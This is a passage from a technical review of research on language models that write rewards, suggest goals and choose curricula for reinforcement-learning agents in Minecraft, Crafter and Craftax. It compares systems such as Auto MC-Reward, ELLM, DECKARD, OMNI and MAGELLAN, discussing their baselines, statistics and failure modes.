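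The rarity of successes may be one reason for the fall. A diamond episode can last 60,000 steps, so 256,000 frames amount to only about four full-length episodes. Many episodes end earlier, but an agent rewarded only for success would still receive very few rewards in the whole run.

A lack of rewards explains why the agents didn't improve, but not why they got worse. The training term that rewards randomness may be part of the cause. Suppose the imitation policy chooses one action 90% of the time and divides the rest equally among the other 13. With no reward, the published weights for randomness and for drift from the imitation policy would balance when the favoured action's probability had fallen to about 44%. An agent this random would rarely manage the 60 or so attacks in a row needed to break a block. In the videos, sparse-reward agents got stuck looking up, unable to break the blocks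 around them, which is also why so few died.

But this can't be the whole explanation, because MineCLIP's reward hardly varied underground either, and its agents kept a success rate of 40.5% with the same training settings. Until someone explains the collapse, 0.5% isn't a reliable estimate of what reinforcement learning achieves without a written reward.

### A missing baseline

No experiment compares GPT-4's reward with a dense reward written by a person. The script in the table that Li and colleagues call "Naive Handcraft" plays in a fixed way and does not learn. A hand-written reward would have been easy to add. Fan and colleagues had already published one for milking a cow. For diamonds, a person could reward approaching the ore and penalise dying or going near lava.

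GPT-4's code had better information than the other rewards. It could use exact distances, while MineCLIP had to estimate progress from the image. Auto MC-Reward's 4.7-point lead over MineCLIP on diamonds may therefore come from the language model or from the distances. A baseline reward written by a person with the same inputs would show which.

Information about blocks can help agents a great deal in Minecraft. *EviCraft* (2026) tested agents controlled by language models with and without access to the state of the surrounding world that the game had loaded. When the agents could use only what they had perceived in the game, five smaller models reached a diamond in 32–40% of runs. When they could also use the loaded state, they did so in 76–94%. These agents used the information while playing, whereas Li and colleagues' agents benefited from it only through the reward during training, so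 it may have helped them much less.

Newer research has begun to make the missing comparison. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) covers 13 environments, including MiniGrid rooms and simulated robots. It compares reward code written in a single attempt, revised reward code, the sparse reward, random network distillation, and hand-written rewards with carefully tuned bonuses.

### How firm are the gaps?

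Li and colleagues report one number per method, with no spread across training runs and no count of test episodes. The 0.5% success rate implies at least about 180 episodes, since one success in fewer would round to a higher figure. The 6.3-point gap between Auto MC-Reward and imitation on diamonds would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of about 5 points with 200 episodes per method, or about 2 points with 1,000. Without the episode count, readers can't tell whether the diamond result is partly luck. The gains over imitation for trees and cows are too large for luck in the test episodes to explain.

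Differences between training runs are a bigger worry, as Fan and colleagues' widely varying results for milking a cow showed. When a language model writes the reward, the code also varies from one attempt to the next. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) found that the average reward function a language model wrote for their tasks failed, and that finding a good one took several attempts.

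Revision doesn't reliably fix this. In *MLREF*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that performance swung sharply between rounds in two earlier systems that revise reward code for simulated robots. Their own system goes back to the previous version when a round goes badly. Auto MC-Reward keeps whatever the last round produced, so its results may depend on when the researchers stopped.

Other groups could settle the matter by repeating the experiments, but none is known to have done so. Cardenoso and Caarls describe Auto MC-Reward, and Liu and colleagues cite it, but both groups compare their own systems with EUREKA, a 2023 system for writing robot rewards, and leave Auto MC-Reward out of their experiments.

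### Other routes to a diamond

Agents have also obtained diamonds without rewards written by a language model, and Li and colleagues list several in what they call a rough comparison. GITM has the highest rate, at 55.0%, and needs no reward because scripts carry out its plans. The agents that learned from its play reached 36.5% in forests, though without GITM's information about surrounding blocks. VPT, which predates the work on rewards from language models, has a rate of 20.0% and used reinforcement learning with a reward that people specified.

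The list's 0.01% rate for DreamerV3 is out of date. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3 as a general learning algorithm. It learns a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action, and improves its policy by practising on those predictions. In a 2024 revision of the paper, the agents obtained diamonds in 0.4% of episodes after 100 million steps, and all ten agents found at least one diamond during training. *Nature* published the work in April 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*.

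DreamerV3 had no human play to imitate. It received a reward of +1 the first time in an episode that it obtained each of 12 items, from a log to a diamond, with tiny adjustments for lost and regained health. Three other algorithms, including PPO, trained with the same reward for the same number of steps and never found a diamond. Hafner told Scientific American (2025) that DreamerV3 needs around nine days of continuous play to find one, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert.

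*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that practised entirely inside a world model trained on 2,541 hours of recorded human play and did no exploring of its own. Its rewards came from event labels in the recordings, which mark when a player completed one of 20 tasks. During testing, a fixed list of instructions led it from one task to the next. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and obtained a diamond in 0.7%.

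| System | How it learned | Reward | Diamond obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GITM | Language-model plans and hand-written scripts | None | 55.0% |
| VPT | Online video, then its own play | Specified by people | 20.0% |
| Auto MC-Reward (forest) | VPT's network and GITM's play, then its own play | Written by GPT-4 | 36.5% |
| DreamerV3 | Its own play only | +1 for each of 12 items | 0.4% |
| Dreamer 4 | Recorded human play only | Success on each of 20 tasks | 0.7% |

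These percentages can't be used to rank the rewards, because the conditions differ too much. Dreamer 4 had 60 minutes per episode and had to craft with a mouse. DreamerV3 had 30 minutes, but it could craft with a single action and break blocks faster. DreamerV3 also trained with its reward for about 390 times as many steps as one Auto MC-Reward run, but Auto MC-Reward's agents started with skills that DreamerV3 had to discover.

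Still, both Dreamer systems obtained diamonds with rewards that only check whether the agent has completed a step, and that include nothing about lava, search patterns or how a good player behaves. An agent can therefore succeed without such detail in its reward, as long as it reaches the states where it can pass the simple checks. DreamerV3 reached them through long practice with a better learning algorithm, and Dreamer 4 through recordings of people who had already reached them. Exploration is thus a large part of the difficulty, though the lists of items and tasks also provide human guidance. Rewarding only the diamond would be a much harder test.

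*World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* (2024) keeps the main reward fixed and adds goals from GPT-4 to an agent that learns with a world model. After 100 million steps, the agent's average score on the diamond task was 10.0, compared with 9.1 for DreamerV3. The task gives one point for each item along a route that people had already laid out, so the hints helped the agent get about one more item per episode.

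Learning to play from scratch is still slow. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) introduces an agent called Mirror and compares it with DreamerV3 after about 10 million steps. Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of episodes and DreamerV3 in 1.7%, even though DreamerV3 had task rewards and easier controls. Neither agent got a diamond within the 30-minute limit.

Language models can now play the game themselves. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026), a group of agents completed the game in a session that cost about $810. In *EviCraft*, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese model, reached a diamond in 72% of runs using only what it had perceived.

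For the smaller models in that test, finding the ore was still the main obstacle. They knew the route to an iron pickaxe and could follow it, making one in 82–92% of runs, but fewer than half of those runs led to a diamond. Doubling the time limit raised one model's rate only from 32% to 46%. An agent with the right goal and the right tool still has to cover a lot of ground without dying, and GPT-4's lava penalty helped Li and colleagues' agents do that.

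## How can a language model suggest goals while the agent plays?

In ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), the agent first practises in the game without a task, earning reward for doing things that a language model suggests along the way. People then give it a task to see whether the practice helped. Auto MC-Reward, by contrast, needs a description of the task before training can start.

Du and colleagues wanted the suggestions to be varied, so that some would resemble whatever task came later. The suggestions also had to make sense to a person (drinking water, for example, but not walking into lava) and be possible in the agent's current situation.

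### One step of ELLM in Crafter

At each step, the captioner reads the simulator's internal map and lists the types of objects in view, the object the agent is facing and the items it carries. If the agent's food level is low, the caption also includes the word "hungry". Codex, an OpenAI model trained on computer code, receives the caption together with a list of permitted verbs and two example scenes with sample answers. It outputs a list of suggestions.

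The agent then acts, and a second captioner describes what it did in a couple of words, such as "eat cow". A small language model, SentenceBERT, converts this caption c and each suggestion g into lists of numbers, E(c) and E(g), which point in similar directions when the phrases have similar meanings. The cosine similarity measures how well they line up:

Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

It is 1 for identical phrases and close to 0 for unrelated ones. With k suggestions g₁ to gₖ, the reward is

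r = max Δ(c, gᵢ) if this maximum is above a threshold T, and 0 otherwise.

A filter also removes any suggestion that the agent has already carried out in the same episode.

In one example scene from the prompt, the agent sees water, grass, a cow and a diamond, and it is facing the grass and carrying a plant. The suggestions are to drink water, chop grass, attack the cow and place the plant. If the agent chops the grass, the caption matches a suggestion word for word, so the reward is 1. Chopping grass again in the same episode earns nothing. Trying to drink the grass earns a reward only if "drink grass" is similar enough to one of the four suggestions. Each list of suggestions applies to a single step, so to earn the reward for drinking water, the agent has to walk to the water and the model has to suggest drinking again when the agent gets there.

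Du and colleagues changed Crafter so that a language model could help more. The original game has one all-purpose action that chops a tree, drinks water or attacks a zombie, depending on what the agent is facing. They replaced it with combinations of verbs and nouns, which increased the number of actions from 17 to 260 and let the agent try, for example, to eat a zombie. They also made fights easier and reduced the materials needed for a crafting table.

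Asking the model at every step of a 5-million-step run would have taken about 27 hours and cost thousands of dollars. But the captions follow a template and often repeat, so the team could store and reuse its answers.

### What the model's judgement adds

Over five training runs, ELLM agents learned to unlock about 6 of Crafter's 22 achievements per episode, without any reward from the game. Agents trained with random network distillation, or with another bonus for unfamiliar states, unlocked fewer than 3.

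Two other baselines help explain the difference. The Oracle replaces the language model with a hand-written list of every sensible goal possible at each moment. Its agents unlocked about 9 achievements, so even with perfect suggestions they left most of the game unexplored. Novelty rewards the agent the first time in an episode that it tries any combination of verb and noun on the right object, so an agent facing a tree can earn one reward for trying to chop it and another for trying to drink it.

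Novelty uses the same kind of goals and the same once-per-episode filter as ELLM, but it doesn't use a language model to select the goals worth trying. Its agents also unlocked fewer than 3 achievements. The language model's selection of goals therefore accounts for at least half of the gap between Novelty and the Oracle. Li and colleagues did not run this kind of comparison for Auto MC-Reward.

### Bad suggestions and missing ones

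Du and colleagues sorted the suggestions by quality, and did the same for the goals that earned agents a reward. They also tried a second prompt with more instructions but two example goals instead of seven.

| Kind of goal | Example | Suggested | Rewarded | Suggested, second prompt | Rewarded, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Chop a tree | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Against common sense | Attack a plant | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
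| Out of context | Make a table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Impossible in Crafter | Place lava | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

The game filters out many of the errors. An agent can't place lava, so that suggestion never leads to a reward. But it can attack a plant, which is why goals that go against common sense are twice as common among the rewarded goals as among the suggestions.

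With the second prompt, more than half of the rewarded goals made no sense, yet in a preliminary experiment the agents explored about as well as before. The filter lets a senseless goal earn a reward only once per episode, so it wastes little time. The agent still has a reason to pursue useful goals as long as they are also on the list. The Novelty results suggest this has a limit, since agents did badly when every senseless combination earned a reward.

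A missing goal does more harm. Codex never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, and half of Crafter's achievements are making that pickaxe or doing things that require it, from collecting stone to collecting a diamond. ELLM's agents therefore had no reward to guide them toward that half of the achievements. Du and colleagues propose adding a novelty bonus, telling the model what the agent has already achieved, or putting more knowledge of the game into the prompt.

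The first prompt contained a lot of human guidance. Agents earned rewards for ten sensible actions, and six of those were among the seven goals in the prompt's example answers. The second prompt contained much less guidance and worked about as well, so the examples don't explain the whole result. But the first prompt's 64.9% overstates what the model came up with unaided.

Suggestions in this table count as good if they are sensible and possible, even if a person would not choose them next. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the choices of five language models with those of 175 people. In each round of the game, the player picks one of six potions and tries to guess its recipe. People gradually learned several recipes and then rehearsed them in turn, while most of the models tended to stay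 with the same potion. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B brewed more potions successfully than people did, but their scores dropped in a surprise test on all six. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the most human-like choices.

This result comes from 2025 models in a simple game, so it may not carry over to newer models or to Crafter. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a language model's goals reflect what people find worth doing. In ELLM, much of the variety comes from a rule that people wrote, the once-per-episode filter. When Du and colleagues removed it, agents repeated a few easy goals and stopped exploring widely.

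### Using the practice for a later task

After the practice phase, Du and colleagues gave the agents seven tasks, such as placing a crafting table, making a wooden sword and chopping four trees in a row. Fine-tuning, in which the same network continues training with the new task's reward, worked poorly in Crafter for every method, including the Oracle. The agents often lost their skills early in this training, even the habit of walking around and touching things.

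The cause is probably a change in how often rewards arrive. ELLM's agents learn by deep Q-learning, in which a network predicts how much future reward each action will bring. Rewards are frequent during practice, so the predictions are high. When the new task rewards the agent much less often, its usual actions bring less than predicted, and training makes it less likely to choose them.

The researchers got better results with a second approach, in which they trained a new agent from scratch and used the old policy only to explore. A deep Q-learning agent normally explores by taking some actions at random, and the old policy supplied half of these actions instead. With this approach, ELLM was the only method that had some success on all seven tasks, though results varied widely between runs. The best version also received a human-written list of the steps each task required.

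This is what exploration shaping would look like, since the old policy helped only by taking the new agent to states worth learning about.

Fine-tuning did work in Housekeep, a simulated home in which a robot puts misplaced objects where people think they belong. The correct places came from a survey, so the suggested goals nearly matched the final task. The language model output yes or no for each pairing of an object with a place. It rejected 88–94% of the wrong places in the four test rooms, but accepted only 50–88% of the correct ones. During practice, ELLM had by far its best results in the two rooms where the model accepted correct places most often.

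Housekeep tests more directly than Crafter whether a language model captures people's intent, because the model's answers can be compared with what people said they wanted. Some answers that differed from people's were still reasonable, such as putting a vase on the living-room table.

### What the captions leave out

ELLM can suggest and reward only what its captioners can describe. The state caption lists the kinds of object in view but not their number or position. One of the seven tasks was to plant two saplings in a row, and Du and colleagues point out that ELLM could not have practised this because its captions cannot describe a row.

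Captions are easy to produce in a simulator that gives access to its internal state. To test imperfect captions, the researchers trained a network to describe the agent's actions from images and some game data, using 847 human-written descriptions and 900 synthetic ones. The network's captions were full sentences, so the researchers lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5.

The new captions led to both kinds of reward error. On average, the reward missed 11% of genuine achievements, and it missed chopping grass every time. People had described that action by its result, collecting a sapling, and SentenceBERT didn't score the two phrases as similar enough. The reward also often went to things the agent hadn't done, especially when two achievements shared a word. For example, chopping a tree usually counted as chopping grass too.

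ELLM's agents did worse with these captions but still explored fairly well over three runs. Even this version relied on the simulator to determine whether an action had succeeded before the network captioned it. A robot or a commercial game might not offer such a check.

### Guessing Minecraft's recipes

Another way to handle a language model's errors is to treat its suggestions as guesses and test them. *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep?* (Nottingham, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2023) did this in Minecraft with a system called DECKARD. Before training began, Codex wrote a recipe for each of 391 items, including any tool or workbench it required. The recipes form a graph with arrows from each item to the items it helps to make.

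Codex guessed the right ingredients for 66% of the items, and the right ingredients in the right quantities for 55%. For the 37 items involved in making tools, those figures were 81% and 69%.

DECKARD then alternates between two phases:

1. In the Dream phase, it picks an item that the agent has never obtained but that, according to the graph, is one step beyond those it has. If there is a target item, it considers only items on the predicted route to the target.
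2. In the Wake phase, the agent gathers the known ingredients and tries to obtain the new item. If it succeeds, DECKARD marks the item as verified and corrects the graph to match what happened.

The agent starts from the VPT network and learns a separate policy for each material it has to collect. The language model influences which items the agent tries to get, and the agent receives a reward when the game registers the item in its inventory.

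DECKARD learned to craft a stone pickaxe in 2.6 million steps with Codex's guesses and 32 million without them. It took longer without the guesses because it trained policies for an average of fifteen materials, most of which a stone pickaxe doesn't require. This is one of the clearest examples of exploration shaping in the research, because the guesses made learning twelve times faster but didn't change the finished agent's success rate.

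DECKARD also recovers from wrong guesses. Codex predicted that players can pick up glass without tools or crafting, but the agent eventually learned how to make glass and added the correct recipe to the graph. If the agent has failed a set number of times to get each item one step ahead, it stops following the graph and explores from anything it has already obtained. A missing recipe therefore only delays the agent, whereas the missing pickaxe in ELLM blocked it. When the researchers added or deleted arrows in a correct graph, the agent still learned faster than it did with no graph.

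Much of this depends on Minecraft's inventory, which lists exactly what the agent has. Nottingham and colleagues note that their method needs a world already described in language, and it assumes that the same recipe always gives the same result.

### Goals from code and from the game's manual

Newer systems try to prevent bad goals, mostly by giving the language model more information about the game. Researchers usually test these systems on Crafter or Craftax-Classic, a much faster version of Crafter. The agents also receive the game's reward for achievements, so the suggested goals have to improve on a reward that already works to some extent.

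In SGRL (Qi et al., 2025), a language model writes a Python program that takes a text description of the agent's situation and returns three goals with priorities. The prompt lists every achievement and the materials and tools each item requires, so the program can check whether a goal is feasible. Every 2 million steps, a language model adjusts the priorities to suit the agent's progress.

SGRL adds the goals to the agent's input and uses them to restrict its actions, but gives no separate reward for reaching them. If the goal is to make a stone pickaxe, for example, the agent can move or craft the pickaxe, but it can't go to sleep. There is no restriction at the start of training. It reaches full strength 40% of the way through and is gone by 80%. Lifting it gradually limits the damage from a bad goal. In runs of 10 million steps, agents scored 43.9% with this schedule and 38.5% when the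 restriction was permanent.

*Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Teng and colleagues, 2025) describes SGA-ACR, a system that gives its language models even more information. One model reads the paper that introduced Crafter and part of the game's code, and extracts a graph of subgoals with their requirements and effects. During training, one copy of a smaller model proposes several plans of three subgoals each, a second copy checks them against the graph, and a third rewrites them if necessary. The system also records how often the agent completes each subgoal, and the planners favour subgoals with high success rates.

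SGA-ACR gives the agent an extra reward for completing a subgoal, but only the first time within each plan. After a million steps of Crafter, agents scored 17.6% with this rule, 16.1% with no extra reward, and 15.5% with an extra reward for every repetition. The spreads between runs overlap, but the ranking is consistent with what happened when Du and colleagues removed ELLM's filter.

The information about the game mattered more to SGA-ACR's score. Without the graph and the other facts from the paper and code, the score fell to 13.1%, below the 14.9% scored by an agent trained by PPO without a language model. After 5 million steps, the full system reached 29.6%, compared with 27.7% for the next-best method, whose language model worked out the game's causal structure during play. SGA-ACR handles infeasible goals well largely because people had already documented which goals are feasible,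 as the researchers acknowledge.

### Learning when a goal is due

In November 2026, the SGRL team published *Goal-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026), in which they trained the language model itself to suggest better goals. They started with a small model that accepts images and text, and trained it on 2 million pairs of plans, each with a preferred and a rejected plan for the same situation. Many rejected plans came from slightly earlier or later in the same episode, so their goals were sensible but out of date or premature. Others had the right goals in the wrong order.

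The preferred plan was whatever an SGRL-style program, written by DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus 4.7, had chosen at that point in the game. No person expressed these preferences, so the training teaches the small model to favor the plans another planner would choose, and those may or may not be the plans people would prefer.

The table shows scores on Craftax-Classic after 5 million steps, with the spread across runs.

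| Source of goals | Score |
|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 24.8 ± 5.7% |
| Small model without further training | 26.7 ± 3.3% |
| ELLM | 28.4 ± 2.5% |
| AdaRefiner (goals revised using feedback from the agent) | 28.5 ± 2.3% |
| Small model trained only to imitate preferred plans | 32.1 ± 0.7% |
| SGRL with code by DeepSeek-R1 | 33.8 ± 1.5% |
| Small model trained on preferred and rejected plans | 34.9 ± 0.7% |

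Of the 8.2 points that the small model gained from training, 5.4 came from imitating the earlier planner and 2.8 from learning to reject badly timed plans. The new system scored 1.1 points higher than SGRL, a difference within the spread of SGRL's own runs. It found its first diamond after 3.38 million steps, compared with 3.71 million for SGRL, but both systems rarely found diamonds.

These 5 million steps also don't include the 90 million steps of play from which the team collected its training data. In a third of those, the agent started with an iron pickaxe so that it would reach diamonds more often.

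The scores for ELLM and AdaRefiner come from the team's earlier tests, in which both received new goals at most once every 200 steps to save money. ELLM was designed to get new suggestions at every step, so many of its goals would have been out of date. ELLM's lead over PPO is also small compared with the spread of PPO's results.

The methods also take different amounts of time to run the same number of steps. At the speeds Qi and colleagues measured, 5 million steps take about 6 minutes with PPO, 45 minutes with SGRL and 15 hours with ELLM. PPO could have trained for about 36 million steps in the 45 minutes SGRL needs. Agents learn more from each step with language-model goals, which matters most where steps are slow or expensive, as they are for robots. In a simulator this fast, training for more steps without a language model might work just as well.

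### The state a subgoal leaves behind

Rewarding an agent for each subgoal it completes has another problem, even when every subgoal is sensible and well timed. Gallego (2026) studied this problem in *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, using the full version of Craftax, where the player descends through eight increasingly difficult levels. Language models wrote and revised the agent's entire policy as a program, so there was no reinforcement learning.

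Gallego gives an example with two ways of carrying out a subgoal. One succeeds 90% of the time but leaves the agent so weak that it then has only a 20% chance of finishing the game. The other succeeds 80% of the time and leaves the agent with a 50% chance of finishing. The first leads to success in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of attempts and the second in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, yet a reward for completing the subgoal would favour the first. In practice too, program changes that helped the agent reach the next level tended to make it less likely to reach the last one.

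The program reached the last level in 0.29% of test games when the language models had only the results of whole games as feedback, and in 50.49% after several changes to that feedback. One of the most important changes was to restart the game from saved positions and judge each revision by whether the agent eventually reached the last level.

ELLM and SGA-ACR both reward a completed goal regardless of the agent's condition afterwards, so an agent that is close to starving gets the same reward for the goal as one that is well fed. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a Craftax agent that is rewarded only for the goal assigned to it at the start of the episode, though it can pursue a goal it has already learned, for 32 steps at a time, to help it reach another.

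## How can a language model choose which task to learn next?

An agent in an open world always has more tasks to learn, but most of them are small variations on what it can already do. For example, once it can collect one piece of wood, it can practise collecting two, three or four. ELLM's suggestions cover only what the agent could do at the current step, but a system that trains an agent on many tasks also has to choose which ones are worth learning.

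### Learning progress

The usual numerical answer is learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. The training system tests the agent on every task at regular intervals and keeps two running averages of each success rate. One, p_recent, follows the latest results closely, and the other, p_gradual, lags behind. Learning progress is the gap between them,

LP = |p_recent − p_gradual|

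and the system mostly picks tasks with a large gap. The gap is zero for tasks the agent has mastered and for tasks it always fails. Because the formula ignores the sign, the system also goes back to tasks that the agent is starting to forget.

Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* why the success rate alone is a worse guide than learning progress. Minecraft players can collect jungle planks only in a jungle. If the agent starts in a jungle 20% of the time, its success rate at collecting them can't rise above 20%, however skilled it is. A system that favours tasks of medium difficulty would keep choosing this task after the agent had nothing left to learn from it, whereas learning progress on the task would fall to zero.

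The team trained agents to obtain any of 107 Minecraft items on request. An agent whose tasks were chosen by learning progress, with a bonus for items it couldn't yet obtain reliably, learned to get 82 of the items in at least 5% of attempts. With tasks chosen at random and no bonus, the agent learned to get 17. Some of the gain came from the bonus. The team found that results varied little between runs, so it published one run per method.

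A system that chooses tasks by learning progress still can't distinguish a new skill from a dull variation. Suppose an agent can collect one piece of wood and is improving at ten other tasks: making a wooden pickaxe, and collecting 2, 3, 4 and so on up to 10 pieces of wood. If its success rate on each has just risen from 20% to 30%, all ten have a learning progress of 0.1, and the system picks the pickaxe one time in ten. If the list went up to 1,000 pieces, it would pick the pickaxe one time in a thousand. As the agent masters the smaller numbers, their learning progress disappears, but larger numbers take their place.

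### Adding a judgement of interest

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to filter out boring tasks. To set how often the agent practises each task, OMNI first gives the task a weight based on the agent's learning progress. Changes at low success rates count more, so a rise from 5% to 10% counts about 25 times as much as one from 85% to 90%. OMNI then multiplies the weight of every task that the language model labels boring by 0.001. In the wood example, the nine variations would have a combined weight of 0.0009 and the pickaxe 0.1, so OMNI would pick the pickaxe more than 99% of the time.

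The labels depend on what the agent can already do. OMNI marks the task with the highest success rate, say collecting wood, as interesting. The language model then picks out the tasks that would be boring for a player who can collect wood, such as collecting two pieces of wood. OMNI marks the remaining task with the highest success rate as interesting and repeats the process until every task has a label.

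For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues removed hunger and enemies from Crafter and gave the agent one task at a time, with a reward of 1 for completing it. They used three groups of tasks:

- 15 interesting tasks, which are the game's own achievements without those related to survival;
- 90 boring tasks, which repeat the interesting ones with larger numbers;
- 1,023 tasks that stand for anything far too hard, on which the agent always fails.

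GPT-3 supplied the labels. The researchers trained ten agents with each method for 100 million steps, and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

| How the system picks tasks | Tasks learned (of 105 possible) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
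| Learning progress and GPT-3's labels (OMNI) | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Agents trained with OMNI hardly practised the boring tasks, but they also learned roughly 68 of them, compared with 46 for agents trained with learning progress alone. For example, an agent that can make an iron pickaxe already has most of the skills it needs to make two.

OMNI did about as well as a version with labels written by the researchers. This is weak evidence that language models capture much of what people find interesting, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, because the prompt included examples of the rule GPT-3 had to apply. In each of its three worked examples, the boring tasks were exactly those that repeated a mastered task with a different number. The researchers' own labels followed nearly the same rule. A short program that ignored the numbers could have done the same task as GPT-3.

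In another experiment, the researchers added tasks with synonymous names, such as "gather wood", which has the same success test as "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled these boring for an agent that could already do the original task. That would be a reasonable guess about a human learner, but the agent knew no English and had to learn from practice that the two phrases meant the same thing. In these shorter runs, OMNI's agents learned 307 tasks, barely more than the 302 with learning progress alone and far fewer than the 389 with the researchers' own labels. The number rose to 393 after the researchers noticed the problem and explained in the prompt that the agent lacked this knowledge.

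Zhang and colleagues also tried OMNI without a fixed list of tasks, in a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR. GPT-4 received lists of what the agent could and couldn't do, proposed new tasks, and wrote a success test for each as a sequence of object states. For picking up an apple and putting it down, the test checks that the agent is holding the apple and later that it isn't. Agents learned 13 tasks this way. They learned 2 when the system generated tasks at random and chose among them by learning progress, and none when it both generated and chose tasks at random.

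However, each method's agents were tested only on their own tasks, and the random ones could be very demanding. One random task involved breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and slicing some bread, while GPT-4's suggestions included picking up a knife. The result shows that a language model can propose tasks an agent can manage, but gives little evidence about whether those tasks were the interesting ones.

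### Writing the world as well as the task

In the kitchen, GPT-4 could propose only tasks that the existing room allowed. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, removed this limit by having language models write the environment too. Their system keeps an archive of every task that agents have learned or failed to learn, and works in a loop:

1. It takes a random task from the archive, along with the tasks most similar to it, and a language model proposes a new one in words.
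2. A language model writes Python code for the world, the reward, the conditions that end an episode, and a separate success test. If the code fails to run, the model has up to five attempts to fix it.
3. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it adds nothing interesting.
4. An agent trains on the task, starting from the policy for the most similar task that an agent has learned.
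5. If the agent fails the success test, a language model revises the environment, for example by making it easier, and the agent tries again. After a fixed number of failures, the task enters the archive as failed.

The second check for interest is there because the model that proposes tasks receives only a small part of the archive and might repeat a task from the rest.

In one run, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system rejected 1 as uninteresting. Agents learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments before learning to cross a bridge with both. After an agent failed to push a box onto a moving platform, the system proposed other platform tasks that didn't involve boxes.

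The success tests were less reliable than the ones people write for Minecraft. Fifty people judged whether agents had completed their tasks, and their verdicts matched the generated tests 72.7% of the time. An agent never trains on the success test, so it has less opportunity to exploit mistakes there than in the reward. But a language model writes both the test and the reward from the same description, so one misunderstanding can affect both. If a test wrongly passes an agent, the system may then set harder tasks that require a skill the agent doesn't have.

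Faldor and colleagues also ran two reduced versions of the system, one without the archive and one without any request for interesting tasks. Both produced less varied tasks than the full system, and fewer tasks that were both learned and interesting. The result for interesting tasks is partly circular, because a language model decided which tasks counted as interesting. The result for variety doesn't rely on such a judgement, but it comes from runs without any training, in which the researchers assumed that agents could learn every task.

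People still make many of the decisions. Faldor and colleagues chose the physics simulator, a robot with six possible actions, three starting tasks, the learning algorithm, and the prompts, including what "interesting" should mean. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) similarly argues that something engineers built still defines what counts as progress for curiosity methods and agents that invent their own goals.

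### Measuring progress on goals the agent has never tried

OMNI-EPIC trains a separate policy for each task and doesn't use measured learning progress to choose between tasks. In *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, Pourcel, Carta and colleagues (2024) train a single autotelic agent (one that sets its own goals) on all its goals. A language model writes each goal as reward code, using estimates of how difficult and learnable the goal is, and the system then picks goals by learning progress. In preliminary experiments, this system produced a larger share of learnable goals than a version of OMNI-EPIC adapted to a single agent.

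As the number of goals grows, testing the agent on each one takes too much computation. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model to predict the agent's success rate from the wording of a goal and a description of the scene. The system saves earlier versions of this predictor and estimates learning progress by comparing the current prediction with an older one. When the agent gets better at growing one kind of plant, the predictions for similar plants rise too, even for those it has never tried to grow.

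The team tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects and grows plants and animals. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without the water needed to grow plants first. Only 0.1% involved growing carnivores. Among the methods that didn't need people to sort the goals into groups beforehand, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success on every type of goal. A method that was given such groups learned faster, mainly because it could set aside all the impossible goals at once.

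MAGELLAN uses a language model's knowledge to identify similar goals, not to judge which are worthwhile. Given a thousand ways to collect wood, it would presumably predict the agent's progress on them accurately and then have the agent practise them.

### Successors in 2026

*CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) gives the language model the game's source code, so it doesn't have to guess the recipes. The model writes each skill as a short program with a success test and a list of requirements, each linked to another skill. If the target is a stone pickaxe and the agent has no stone, the program switches to mining stone. If the agent also lacks the wooden pickaxe needed to mine stone, the program switches to making one. The agent earns a reward for each step it completes.

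A language model checks each new skill for correctness, feasibility and novelty. The system then adds the skill to its collection only if the agent's success rate on it rises by at least 5 percentage points in a trial. On Craftax-Classic, the agents' median success rate was six times that of earlier methods, and only these agents reliably made iron tools and mined diamonds. In AI2-THOR, where the language model had only a description of the starting state, median success was 66.7% across 98 achievements, compared with 0% for both ELLM and OMNI. People had defined these achievements, so the scores are evidence that the agents learned things people consider worth doing, but not that the language model could have compiled the list.

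In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) have a language model write practice levels for a fixed final task, doing well in the full version of Craftax. One level provides extra materials and a ready-made workstation so that the agent can learn to make iron armour. Once the agent can do this, a new level removes most of the help. After 2 billion steps, agents trained this way scored 48.33 on average, compared with 41.54 for the next-best method, ordinary training on the full game.

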